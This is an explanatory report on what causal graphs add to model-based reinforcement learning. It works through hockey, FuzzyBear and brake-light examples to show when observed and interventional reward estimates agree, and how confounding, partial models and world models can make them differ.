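# What a causal graph adds to model-based reinforcement learning

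## Models of an environment, causal graphs and the three kinds of question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and has to find a way of acting that brings in as much reward as possible over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also has a model of the environment, which predicts the reward and new situation that will follow any action in any situation. The agent chooses its actions by working out their consequences in the model.

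Causal modelling developed separately, in econometrics, statistics and, from the 1990s, the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its basic object is a graph showing which variables directly influence which others, and its basic problem is that two things can be correlated without one causing the other. In an example of Pearl's, visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but avoiding the doctor does not make people healthier. An agent that plans is predicting the effects of its own actions, so a causal model seems a natural choice. It is harder to say what a causal model adds to an ordinary predictive one, and the answer depends on where the data came from and which question the agent has to answer.

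### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical description of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action, and that earlier history has no further influence.

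A small ice-hockey example from Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, is enough to illustrate nearly everything below. Its state consists of three yes-or-no variables, written 1 for yes and 0 for no: player health (PH), closeness to the goal (CG) and goalie health (GH). At the start each is the toss of a fair coin, so there are eight equally likely starting states. The action SH is 1 if the player shoots and 0 if the player passes. The reward SC is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, according to the rule

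SC = PH × CG × SH × (1 − GH).

A goal therefore requires a healthy player close to the net to shoot against an unhealthy goalie. (One displayed formula in the 2024 preprint omits PH from this rule, but the paper's table of structural equations includes it, and the paper's results depend on it.) The health of the player and goalie stays the same throughout an attack, but the player's closeness to the net changes. A shot ends the attack whether or not it goes in, a pass continues the attack with probability 1/2, and an attack that has ended cannot restart. This is a very crude model of hockey, but every probability in it can be worked out by hand.

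A policy is a rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. The player in the example follows a policy without any randomness, SH = PH × CG: shoot when healthy and close, otherwise pass. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, each discounted by γ once for every step of delay. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value V(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following the policy. The action value, or Q-function, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s first and following the policy after that. Each is defined in terms of the other by the Bellman equation:

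Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The sum in the first line is over next states s′, and the sum in the second is over actions a. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, which is the sum of all possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability.

In the state where the player is healthy and close and the goalie is unhealthy, a shot always scores and ends the attack, so its Q-value is 1. The player's policy is to shoot here, so V is also 1. A pass earns no immediate reward. It leads back to the same state, worth 1, with probability 1/2, and otherwise the attack ends, worth 0, so with γ = 1 the pass has a Q-value of 1/2. If the goalie is healthy, both actions are worth 0. An agent with the right P and R can compute these values for every state, and also look for the best policy, without playing any games.

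That calculation is planning, and the pair P and R is the model. Most reinforcement learning agents start without a model. A model-free method learns a policy or a Q-function directly from experience. A model-based method is given a model or estimates one from data, then plans with it or uses it to generate extra training data. Schulte and Poupart trace the second use to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna system, which added simulated transitions to the real ones. By this definition, a model does not have to be causal. A table of how often state s′ followed state s and action a in some dataset qualifies.

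### What the learner sees, and who produced the data

Agents often cannot see the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case as an MDP in which some state variables are latent, meaning that the agent never observes them directly. Earlier observations then become useful because they carry information about the latent variables. For example, a healthy player who shoots from close range and misses can conclude that the goalie is healthy. In the standard treatment, the agent summarises such information in a belief state, a probability distribution over the latent variables that it updates as observations arrive, and plans over beliefs instead of states.

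Which variables are latent depends on the observer. In the hockey example, the athlete knows CG and PH. A coach who works from match records knows CG, because the records include positions, but not PH. Neither knows GH. The athlete and the coach therefore face different learning problems in the same game.

Reinforcement learning methods also differ in how they get their data. In online learning, the agent acts in the environment and learns from what happens. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the data, and the target policy is the rule that the learner wants to evaluate or improve. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. Online learning can also be off-policy, for instance when an agent stores its past experience and trains a new policy on transitions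 that its older policies produced.

The coach is an offline learner, and the behaviour policy in the coach's data is the athlete's rule, SH = PH × CG. A behaviour policy is executable for a learner if it uses only information that the learner also has. This rule is executable for the athlete but not for the coach, who cannot see PH and so cannot base instructions on it. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), the published version of the preprint, makes executability the key factor in deciding when a learner needs causal reasoning.

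### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. It has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents, or direct causes. In hockey, PH and CG are the parents of SH, because the player decides based on health and position. SC has four parents, PH, CG, SH and GH. The three coin tosses have none. To cover a whole attack, the graph repeats the variables for each time step, with arrows from CG and SH to the next step's CG, and from each health variable to its copy in the next step. No arrow runs from a later step to an earlier one.

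Arrows in a causal graph show only direct influence. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with scurvy. Eating fruit raises the intake of vitamin C, and vitamin C prevents scurvy, so the graph has an arrow from fruit to vitamin C and another from vitamin C to scurvy. It has no arrow from fruit to scurvy, because fruit prevents scurvy only through vitamin C.

Each variable also has a local mechanism, the rule that determines it from its parents. In the probabilistic version, the mechanism for variable Vᵢ is a conditional probability P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents. The probability of a complete assignment of values is the product of these terms:

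P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ).

Any joint distribution factors into conditional probabilities if each variable is conditioned on all the variables before it in some order. The causal graph adds the claim that the parents suffice, which can shorten the factors a good deal. For the five hockey variables at a single time step the formula reads

P(PH) × P(CG) × P(GH) × P(SH | PH, CG) × P(SC | PH, CG, SH, GH).

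The probability that the player is healthy and close to the goal, the goalie is unhealthy, and the player shoots and scores is 1/8. A fair coin toss decides each of the first three conditions, and when all three hold, the shot and the goal are certain.

So far the graph is a compact way of writing down a distribution. It becomes causal through its account of interventions. An intervention do(A = a), in Pearl's notation, sets the variable A to the value a regardless of what would normally have caused it. In the graph this removes every arrow into A. In the product it deletes the factor for A:

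P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(A = a)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables except A,

for assignments in which A has the value a, and zero for all others. This is the truncated product formula. All the other mechanisms stay exactly as they were.

If someone orders the hockey player to shoot, whatever the player's condition, the factor P(SH | PH, CG) drops out, along with the arrows from health and position to the decision. The arrow from PH to SC remains, because the order does not heal an injury. Suppose an injured player close to the goal shoots at an unhealthy goalie and misses. This has probability 0 under the player's own policy, since injured players never shoot, but probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 under do(SH = 1). The intervention produces situations that the original data could never contain, and the formula still gives their probabilities, provided that the mechanism for SC is also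 known for injured players.

The direction of an arrow affects what a causal graph predicts about an intervention. Suppose that 10% of people are ill, and that 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy see a doctor. About 47% of those who visit are then ill. In the correct graph, the arrow runs from illness to visit. Sending everyone to the doctor deletes the factor P(visit | illness) and leaves the distribution of illness unchanged, so 10% of people are still ill. If the arrow is reversed, the factor P(illness | visit) survives the deletion, and the graph predicts that compulsory visits would make 47% of the population ill. Both graphs fit the recorded frequencies, so ruling one out requires knowledge from outside them, in this case of how illness and visits come about.

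In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) define a policy as an intervention that replaces the mechanism for the action and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. If the coach tells players to shoot half the time when they are close, a factor that depends on CG alone replaces P(SH | PH, CG). Fixing the action at one value is the special case in which the policy doesn't depend on any other variable.

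Graphs also make it easy to state what can go wrong with borrowed data. A confounder is a common cause of the action and its outcome that is missing from the learner's data. PH is a confounder for the coach because it influences both the decision to shoot and the chance of a goal, and the match records lack it. GH is also missing from the records, but it is not a confounder because the player's decision does not depend on it. The example has no confounder for the athlete, who sees PH. A confounded MDP is one whose data come from a behaviour policy that responded to a variable the learner does not see.

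Asking how the same attack would have gone if the player had acted differently requires more than a graph with probabilities attached. It requires a structural causal model, or SCM, which is a causal graph with a deterministic function for each variable and a probability distribution over unobserved noise. All the randomness is in the noise, so once the noise has its values, the functions determine everything else. The rules SH = PH × CG and SC = PH × CG × SH × (1 − GH) already have this form, with the three coin tosses supplying the randomness. To write the chance of keeping the puck after a pass in the same form, let K be another fair coin, and let the next value of CG be CG × (1 − SH) × K. An intervention now replaces the function for the action with a constant. Because the noise variables are separate, they can keep their values while the action changes, which gives the question about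 the same attack a definite meaning.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl arranged questions about cause and effect in a hierarchy, often called the ladder of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues call the activities on its three levels seeing, doing and imagining. Each level has a corresponding kind of question about reward, which Schulte and Poupart illustrate with examples from hockey.

Seeing concerns which things occur together in the data, such as how often a shot is followed by a goal. This is written P(r | s, a), the probability of reward r among recorded cases in which the state was s and somebody chose action a. Passive observation is enough to estimate it.

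A question about doing is a question about the effect of an action, such as "If I take a shot, will I score?" This is P(r | s, do(a)). P(r | s, a) describes the occasions in state s on which players chose to shoot, while P(r | s, do(a)) describes all occasions in state s, with a shot imposed on every one. An agent about to act needs the second probability. A model of reward and next state given the state and do(a) is called an interventional model.

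Imagining questions are about how a past event would have gone if the action had been different. For example, I passed and no goal followed; would a shot have gone in? This is written P(rₐ | s, b, r′), where b and r′ are the action and reward that actually occurred and rₐ is the reward that action a would have brought. No experiment can answer this directly, because nobody can replay the same moment with the other action. Schulte and Poupart divide these counterfactual questions into what-if queries, which take into account the action actually taken but not its outcome, and hindsight queries, which take both into account. The distinction matters for reinforcement learning because the outcome is still unknown when the agent chooses an action.

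Deng and colleagues cite a theorem by Bareinboim and others that the ability to answer questions on one level almost never guarantees the ability to answer those on a higher one. More data of the same kind does not help. Unlimited match records fix every probability of the seeing kind but can still leave the effect of an order to shoot undetermined. Answering such questions also requires assumptions, and a causal graph is one way to state them. An answer is identifiable when the available data and the assumptions in the graph together determine it.

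Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the standard definition of an MDP, with one table of transitions and one of rewards, covers a single level of the hierarchy, which may be seeing or doing. In their example, a store manager decides each day whether to reorder stock, and an unrecorded operating error affects both the decision and the next day's inventory. Among the days on which the store is empty and the manager is seen not to reorder, the store is full the next day with probability 0.1. If a program takes over and decides not to reorder on a day when the store is empty, the probability is 0.82. The numbers are artificial, but a table of either kind of probability has the form of an MDP's transition model, so a planner will accept it, and nothing in the format shows whether it describes the effects of actions.

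### Three claimed advantages

Causal model-based reinforcement learning, in Schulte and Poupart's usage, covers approaches that make use of a given causal model. It inherits the ordinary strengths and weaknesses of model-based methods. On top of these they list three features of its own:

1. It can evaluate the effects of interventions correctly when confounders are present.
2. It has greater expressive power, because a causal model defines interventional and counterfactual models of reward and transition as well as the conditional ones.
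3. Its graph breaks a joint distribution down into local mechanisms.

An agent can benefit from some of these without the others. Correcting for confounders helps only if there are confounders, and Schulte and Poupart expect none when an agent learns from its own exploration. They hold that the gain in expressive power and the local mechanisms can still be useful there. The benefits also require different amounts of knowledge. Answering hindsight queries generally requires the functions and noise, and therefore an SCM or something close to it, whereas a graph alone shows which variables a mechanism may depend on.

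That definition assumes the graph is given. Deng and colleagues concede that a fully specified SCM is usually out of reach, and they regard the graph as an attainable substitute that is sometimes enough to identify the quantity of interest. Bareinboim and colleagues name three sources for a graph: a standard template such as the MDP, prior knowledge of the domain, or an algorithm that learns structure from data. Even a correct graph does not determine the SCM, since many different SCMs share it. The hockey graph is correct by construction because it was drawn from the rules of the game, but a graph of a hospital ward or a warehouse may be wrong. Until this report examines errors in such graphs, its case for each advantage assumes that the given graph is correct.

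## When predictions from data already give the effect of an action

An agent that plans needs P(r | s, do(a)), but it can directly estimate only P(r | s, a) from its data. In much of ordinary reinforcement learning the two are equal, and then a causal graph has nothing to correct. Schulte and Poupart believe that many reinforcement learning researchers already share this intuition, and their paper works out the conditions under which it is true. Their argument that the two are equal in online learning uses a premise about time, a premise about what an agent knows of its own choices, and a lemma about conditioning.

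### From exploration to causal effects

Two variables can be correlated because one influences the other or because something else influences both. Reinforcement learning data are time-stamped, and a reward that follows an action cannot have caused it. If nobody has filtered the records by outcome, a correlation between the two must therefore come from the action's effect, common causes, or both. The reward predicted from seeing an action in the data can then differ from the reward that taking the action would produce only if the learner has failed to account for a common cause.

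An agent that explores for itself should have no such gap. Its own program chooses its actions, and Schulte and Poupart argue that a program's interface determines its possible inputs, and so the possible causes of its outputs. The learner has access to those inputs, so the behaviour policy is executable, even when the agent learns off-policy. For example, an agent using the common ε-greedy exploration rule takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action that currently looks best. This rule differs from the target policy but uses the same observations. The random number is also a cause of the action, but it has no other direct effect, so it cannot produce a misleading correlation.

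It remains to show that access to the causes of an action is enough. Schulte and Poupart call a set of observed variables action sufficient if it contains every direct cause of the action. Apart from a technical condition that excludes redundant arrows, this amounts to saying that the behaviour policy is executable with those observations. Their lemma applies to any causal graph. Let A be the action, let X be a set of other variables that includes all the parents of A, and let Y be any outcomes not in X. Then, whenever x and a occur together with positive probability,

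P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a).

The proof takes a few lines. Write u for the values of all the remaining variables and pa for the values of the parents of A. By the truncated product formula, an intervention deletes a single factor, so for every assignment in which A has the value a,

P(u, y, x, a) = P(a | pa) × P(u, y, x | do(a)).

Since X contains the parents, fixing x also fixes pa, and the factor P(a | pa) is the same for every u and y. Summing both sides over u gives

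P(y, x, a) = P(a | pa) × P(y, x | do(a)),

and summing over y as well gives

P(x, a) = P(a | pa) × P(x | do(a)).

Dividing the first of these sums by the second cancels P(a | pa) and leaves the lemma.

The behaviour policy cancels out when the learner conditions on everything that influenced the agent's choice of action. How the agent chose then makes no difference, provided that it sometimes took the action in question. This also holds for planning, because if the observational and interventional probabilities of rewards and transitions agree for every state and action, the Bellman equation gives the same Q-values from both. The proof uses a graph, but the learner does not need one, because the equality holds whatever the true graph is.

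### The athlete and the coach

In the hockey example, the athlete knows both causes of the decision to shoot, health (PH) and closeness to the goal (CG). When a healthy player shoots from close range, the shot goes in if the goalie is unhealthy, which has probability 1/2. An order to shoot, given to a healthy player close to the goal, also succeeds with probability 1/2:

P(SC = 1 | CG = 1, PH = 1, SH = 1) = P(SC = 1 | CG = 1, PH = 1, do(SH = 1)) = 1/2.

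The coach knows only CG. Injured players never shoot, so every close-range shot in the match records came from a healthy player, and half of them went in. If the coach orders everyone to shoot from close range, half of the players who obey are injured and cannot score:

P(SC = 1 | CG = 1, SH = 1) = 1/2

P(SC = 1 | CG = 1, do(SH = 1)) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

In a talk about the work, Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a story. A coach notices that a rival team scores on half of its close-range shots, tells the home players to shoot whenever they get close, and sees them score on a quarter. The coach concludes that the home players are worse, but they may be just as good, because the rivals shot only when they were healthy.

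An unrecorded cause of the action biases the prediction of the action's effect only if it also influences the outcome. Suppose injured players shot as well as healthy ones, so that the scoring rule became SC = CG × SH × (1 − GH), where GH is the goalie's health. The player's health would still drive the decision to shoot, and the coach still couldn't see it, but the probability of scoring would be 1/2 whether the coach observed a shot or ordered one. Action sufficiency is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the two probabilities to be equal.

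The error spreads from single shots to whole policies. Consider an instruction that the coach could actually give: from close range, shoot with probability 1/2 and otherwise pass. (This is also how often the players in the records shoot from there.) Let V be the value of being close to the goal, with γ = 1 and, as before, a probability of 1/2 that a pass keeps the attack alive. If the coach uses the recorded scoring rate of 1/2,

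V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V = 1/4 + V/4, so V = 1/3.

With the scoring rate under an order, 1/4, the equation becomes

V = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V = 1/8 + V/4, so V = 1/6.

The second answer is right. A goal is possible only in the quarter of close-range attacks in which the player is healthy and the goalie is not. In those attacks the value W satisfies W = 1/2 + W/4, so W = 2/3. The average value over all close-range attacks is therefore a quarter of 2/3, or 1/6.

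The first calculation also simplifies by giving the state after a pass the same value as the state before it, which holds the coach's beliefs about the player's health fixed. In the records, however, only injured players pass from close range, and no goal ever follows such a pass. If the coach took this into account, the second term would be zero and V would be 1/4. That is the value of the athlete's own policy from close range, but it is still not the value of the coach's instruction. The second calculation can safely hold beliefs fixed because players who follow the instruction pass regardless of their health.

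A shot ranks above a pass in both calculations (1/2 versus 1/6 in the first, and 1/4 versus 1/12 in the second). The coach who relies on the records is too optimistic but still chooses the better action. Confounding can also reverse the ranking of two actions, as a later example with bears shows.

### Time order and the brake light

The premise about time can fail if the recording is too coarse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two neural networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning, that is, by learning to predict an expert's actions from the expert's camera images. The first network gets images of the windscreen and dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the expert's actions well,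 but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

Schulte and Poupart point out that if a recording assigns braking and the brake light to the same time step, the recorded state contains an effect of the action. The probability of braking given that the light is on is close to 1. But switching the light on by hand would not make a driver brake, so P(brake | do(light on)) is the ordinary probability of braking.

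The same recording can also cause problems for a planner's model. The lemma's algebra still works when X includes an effect of the action, such as the light, but the resulting probability is for cases in which the light has already come on, which doesn't help a driver who is still deciding whether to brake. And if the light always follows the pedal, the data contain no case with the light on and the brake off, so a model can't learn from them what that combination leads to. The remedy is to leave effects of the action out of the state, and either finer time stamps or a causal graph would show which variables those are.

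Finer time stamps do not make behavioural cloning reliable, however. In most of their experiments, de Haan and colleagues used the expert's previous action, which does come before the current one, as an extra input. They compared identical networks with and without this input in the control tasks MountainCar and Hopper and in three Atari games. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

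De Haan and colleagues also cite results by Wang and others on driving in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But its collision figure was 6.49 compared with 3.38, and it drove about half as far.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a causal problem. De Haan and colleagues say that the cloned policy has mistaken a correlate of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder that affects both the brake and the indicator. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work attributed the failure to a shift in the data, not to causal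 confusion, because once the clone is driving, its own mistakes lead to situations that the expert never met. The 2026 paper describes two common forms of the failure in robots and vehicles, policies that repeat their last action and driving policies that have learned that a stopped car stays stopped. It describes the problem as unsolved under either name.

The dispute makes little difference to Schulte and Poupart's result, because cloning estimates P(action | state), while the lemma concerns P(outcome | state, action). Including the previous action as an input can mislead a clone, but it does no harm in a model of outcomes that also conditions on the causes of the current action. For such a model, the premise about time holds as long as the recorded state contains only things that came before the action.

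### Models that omit what the policy used

One weakness of the premise about self-knowledge is that an agent may have access to everything that influenced its actions and still train a model that leaves some of those influences out.

Memory is one way this can happen. Suppose, in a variant of the hockey example, that a player has two attacks against the same goalie and is healthy and close to the net in both. The player shoots in the first attack and, after a goal, shoots again in the second. A miss shows that the goalie is healthy, so after a miss the player passes. An unhealthy goalie then faces two shots and concedes two goals, while a healthy one faces one shot and concedes none. On average, two of every three shots score, so a model that conditions only on the player's health and position learns a scoring chance of 2/3. If the player were made to shoot in both attacks, only half the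 shots would score. Schulte and Poupart's formal condition covers this case because it requires the model to condition on the agent's belief state, among other inputs, so a model that uses only the latest observation doesn't meet it.

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the same fault in models designed for speed. Predicting several steps ahead normally means generating every intermediate observation, which takes a lot of computation when the observations are images. A partial model skips generating some or all of them. The simplest kind predicts the reward at the end directly from the current state and a list of future actions.

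Their example, FuzzyBear, is a small decision problem. An agent goes into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 1/2. It sees which bear it has met, and then either hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The true value of the plan "visit the forest, then hug whatever is there" is therefore

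1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

A partial model learns the average reward that followed the actions "visit, hug" in the agent's experience. If the agent has sensibly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, that average is close to 1. With s₀ for the starting state, s₁ for the encounter, a₀ and a₁ for the two actions and r₂ for the final reward, the model learns

P(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) P(r₂ | s₁, a₁),

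whereas the effect of carrying out the plan is

P(r₂ | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) P(r₂ | s₁, a₁).

Both formulas sum over the two bears and differ in one term. In the first formula, the hug is evidence about which bear was there. The bear influences both the hug and the reward but is missing from the model, so it is a confounder for the model even though the agent saw it.

The size of the error depends on how the agent behaved. If it hugged both kinds of bear equally often, the model correctly learns 0.25. If it made the right choice nine times out of ten, nine tenths of the hugs went to teddy bears, and the prediction is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. If it made the wrong choice nine times out of ten, the prediction is −0.35. A partial model's predictions can therefore become less accurate as the agent that supplies its data improves. Rezende and colleagues remark that a medical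 model of this kind could learn that leaving hospital makes patients healthier.

The error affects decisions once the agent has an alternative to the forest. In a second version of the problem, the agent can stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. If it enters the forest, its best policy is to look at the bear first, hug it if it is a teddy bear and run otherwise, which earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 on average. Staying at home is therefore optimal, but a planner using the partial model sends the agent to the forest because it predicts a reward of nearly 1 there.

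Replacing the learned prediction with 0.25 would lead to the right choice here but still undervalue the forest, because 0.25 is the value of a fixed list of actions. A planner that compares policies also has to represent decisions that depend on what the agent will see.

### A repair for partial models

Rezende and colleagues repair the model by adding a small variable, z. The agent's internal state must influence its action only through z. Designers control the agent's program, so they can choose such a variable. One choice is the intended action, which the agent selects before ε-greedy exploration occasionally replaces it with a random one. The model then learns to predict z at each step and to predict rewards from z and the executed action.

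This meets the condition of the lemma because z is the only direct cause of the executed action, apart from the random number used for exploration. Exploration is essential because without it the executed action would always equal the intended one, and the data would contain no grizzly hugs that an agent had intended to avoid.

In FuzzyBear, an agent that behaves well intends to hug on half of its forest visits and to run on the other half. Because it sometimes explores instead of following its intention, the model learns that a hug earns 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run. Always hugging therefore earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average, and following the intention earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5. Both figures are correct, and a planner that compares them with the 0.6 for staying at home will stay there. The model doesn't have to generate a picture of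 a bear to compute them. Averaging over the intention z is an example of an adjustment formula, which matters more when somebody else produced the data.

The repaired model can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, the actions and z. If the agent behaved at random, its intentions contain no information about the bear, so the best policy the model can evaluate in the forest is always hugging, which has a value of 0.25. A richer z, such as the full list of action probabilities or the agent's entire internal state, allows more policies but is harder to predict.

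For 500 randomly generated FuzzyBear policies, Rezende and colleagues calculated what each kind of model would learn from unlimited data. Planning with the repaired model always gave an achievable value at least as high as that of the policy that generated the data. The ordinary partial model gave values that were too high when the data came from good policies and too low when it came from bad ones. In another test, an agent learned entirely from simulated experience, using models trained on data from a policy that chose correctly in the forest nine times out of ten. With the ordinary model, the agent predicted a reward above 0.6 but received less. With the repaired model, it received the optimal reward and predicted it correctly.

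Another test used MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game in which the ghosts move at random. All the models learned from the same previously trained player, and a search algorithm then used each model to choose moves. The ordinary partial model led to visibly lower scores. With the repaired model, the search found a much better policy than the player's. In a three-dimensional T-shaped maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right. The repaired model correctly predicted food at the end of about half of its simulated walks, while the ordinary one predicted it too often.

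These experiments date from 2020 and used small environments with built-in randomness, so they do not show how common the fault is elsewhere. The fault affected MuZero, a prominent partial model, less than Rezende and colleagues expected. MuZero is a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, and it predicts ahead from actions without generating observations. Its estimate of the value of a first action is correct, because that action depends only on the starting state, which the model has. This estimate makes the search less likely to enter branches that look good only because of confounding. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses MuZero as an example of a confounded model. In a deterministic game the problem does not arise, because the actions already determine what the agent will see.

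FuzzyBear does not contradict Schulte and Poupart's theorem, since the partial model omits a direct cause of the second action. But the summary "online learning is causal" is incomplete, because the equality holds only if the model conditions on everything the behaviour policy used, or on a variable such as z through which all of that information passed.

### The same fault in current world models

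Many recent planning systems use a world model, a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, often as video. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines one standard type as a model that predicts the next observation from the whole interaction history and the current action. Rezende and colleagues had already proved that models of this form are causally correct if they fit the data perfectly and the data come from the agent's own interaction. In that case the history contains everything the policy used, and the lemma applies at every step.

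Robots often learn from human demonstrations, and the guarantee no longer holds there, because a person steering a robot arm from beside it may react to things that the robot's camera misses. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, warns that predicting the future from a recorded history and action does not automatically predict the effect of that action. Yu defines behaviour sufficiency as the condition that, given the recorded history, nothing known only to the demonstrator affects the choice of action. This is essentially action sufficiency, applied to demonstrations.

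Yu also proves that demonstrations alone, however many, cannot always solve the problem. He constructs a family of two-action environments in which any learner restricted to demonstrations must fall short of the best policy in at least one. This requires some of the environments to produce identical demonstrations but have different best actions. A single informative experiment is enough to remove the shortfall.

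Work on video models tends to assume that this difficulty is absent and study other problems. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the observed and interventional distributions are equal. They find that realistic video is a poor guide to good decisions, and they trace bad decisions to errors in the model and to actions that are rare in the training data. They use measures of both to calculate a certificate that indicates which decisions to trust. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, trusted decisions fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, and the others by 0.38.

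The certificate is useful when its assumption holds, but it would not detect a confounder, because it measures a model's error on recorded examples and a confounded model can match those perfectly. The hockey coach's estimate of 1/2 would pass such a test, because half of the recorded close-range shots went in.

The lemma requires x and a to occur together, which they may not do if the action is rare. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that when a behaviour policy takes nearly the same action every time it reaches a given state, a model can fit the data without using the action. The model then predicts what usually happens next under that policy. The hockey athlete has a similar problem despite knowing every relevant cause. To learn what a shot achieves while injured, the athlete would have to try some, because no number of games under the same policy would show this.

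Another fault affects world models that learn from video without recorded actions. These models infer a "latent action" from each pair of consecutive frames and use it to predict the second frame from the first. According to *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), nothing in this training restricts the latent action to things that a robot can control, so it can also include background changes and camera movement that help predict the next frame. This resembles the brake-light problem because the model calculates the supposed action partly from its own outcome. A robot that later sends a real motor command cannot set those background changes or camera movements.

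The table below lists the main settings and whether a correct causal graph would change the estimated effect of an action.

| Setting | Example | Does the graph change the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent explores for itself, and the model conditions on everything the policy used | Hockey athlete | No; seeing and doing both give 1/2 |
| The target policy is the one that produced the data, and the learner has the same observations | An athlete evaluating current play | No |
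| The data come from others, but the learner sees the whole state | AlphaGo's first training stage, on games by Go masters | No |
| The data come from others, part of the state is hidden, and the behaviour policy is executable | Games played under the coach's own instruction | No |
| The behaviour policy chose actions at random, regardless of the state | A randomised trial | No |
| An unrecorded variable influenced the action but not the outcome | Hockey, if injuries did not affect scoring | No; both give 1/2 |
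| An unrecorded variable influenced both the action and the outcome | Hockey coach | Yes, from 1/2 to 1/4, if the effect is identifiable |
| The agent explores for itself in a random environment, but the model omits later observations that the policy used | FuzzyBear | Yes, from nearly 1 to 0.25 |
| The recorded state includes an effect of the action | Brake light in the same time step as braking | Yes; the graph shows which variable to leave out |
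| The behaviour policy never took the action in that state | Shots by injured players | Not by itself; the learner needs new data or a known mechanism |

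## Computing the effect of an action when something unrecorded influenced it

The hockey coach could correct the recorded scoring rate from 1/2 to 1/4 only because the example specifies how often players are injured and how an injury affects a shot. Records of real decisions seldom include this information. A learner can still sometimes compute the effect of an action from the records if they contain certain other variables and a causal graph shows how those variables relate to the action and its outcome.

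### Two transition models from the same records

*Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) formally defines the confounded MDP. At each step the environment is in a state s and draws a further variable w from a distribution P(w | s). The behaviour policy picks action a with probability β(a | s, w), so it may respond to w. The reward and the next state depend on s, a and w. In one of the paper's examples, drivers brake because the road is icy, but the car's sensors do not register ice, which also causes accidents. The log then shows accidents after braking, but we can't tell from it whether braking caused any of them. The agent that will drive sees only s, so its target policy has the form π(a | s).

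The graph gives the joint probability of w, a and the next state s′ as P(w | s) β(a | s, w) P(s′ | s, a, w). Summing over w, and dividing by the total probability of action a, gives the transition model that a learner would estimate by counting:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(w | s) β(a | s, w) P(s′ | s, a, w) / Σ P(w | s) β(a | s, w).

An intervention deletes the factor β, and the model becomes

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(w | s) P(s′ | s, a, w).

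All the sums are over w. Both formulas average the same mechanism, P(s′ | s, a, w), but with different weights. By Bayes' rule, the weights in the counted model are P(w | s, a), which in the driving example is how common ice was when drivers braked in that state. The weights in the interventional model are P(w | s), which is how common ice is in that state overall. The two models agree if either the behaviour policy or the outcome does not depend on w.

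A planner needs the interventional version in its Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ R(s, do(a)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) V(s′) ],

where the outer sum is over actions, the inner sum is over next states, and R(s, do(a)) is the expected reward, also averaged over w with the weights P(w | s). The planning algorithm itself stays as it was. Only the two tables that go into it change.

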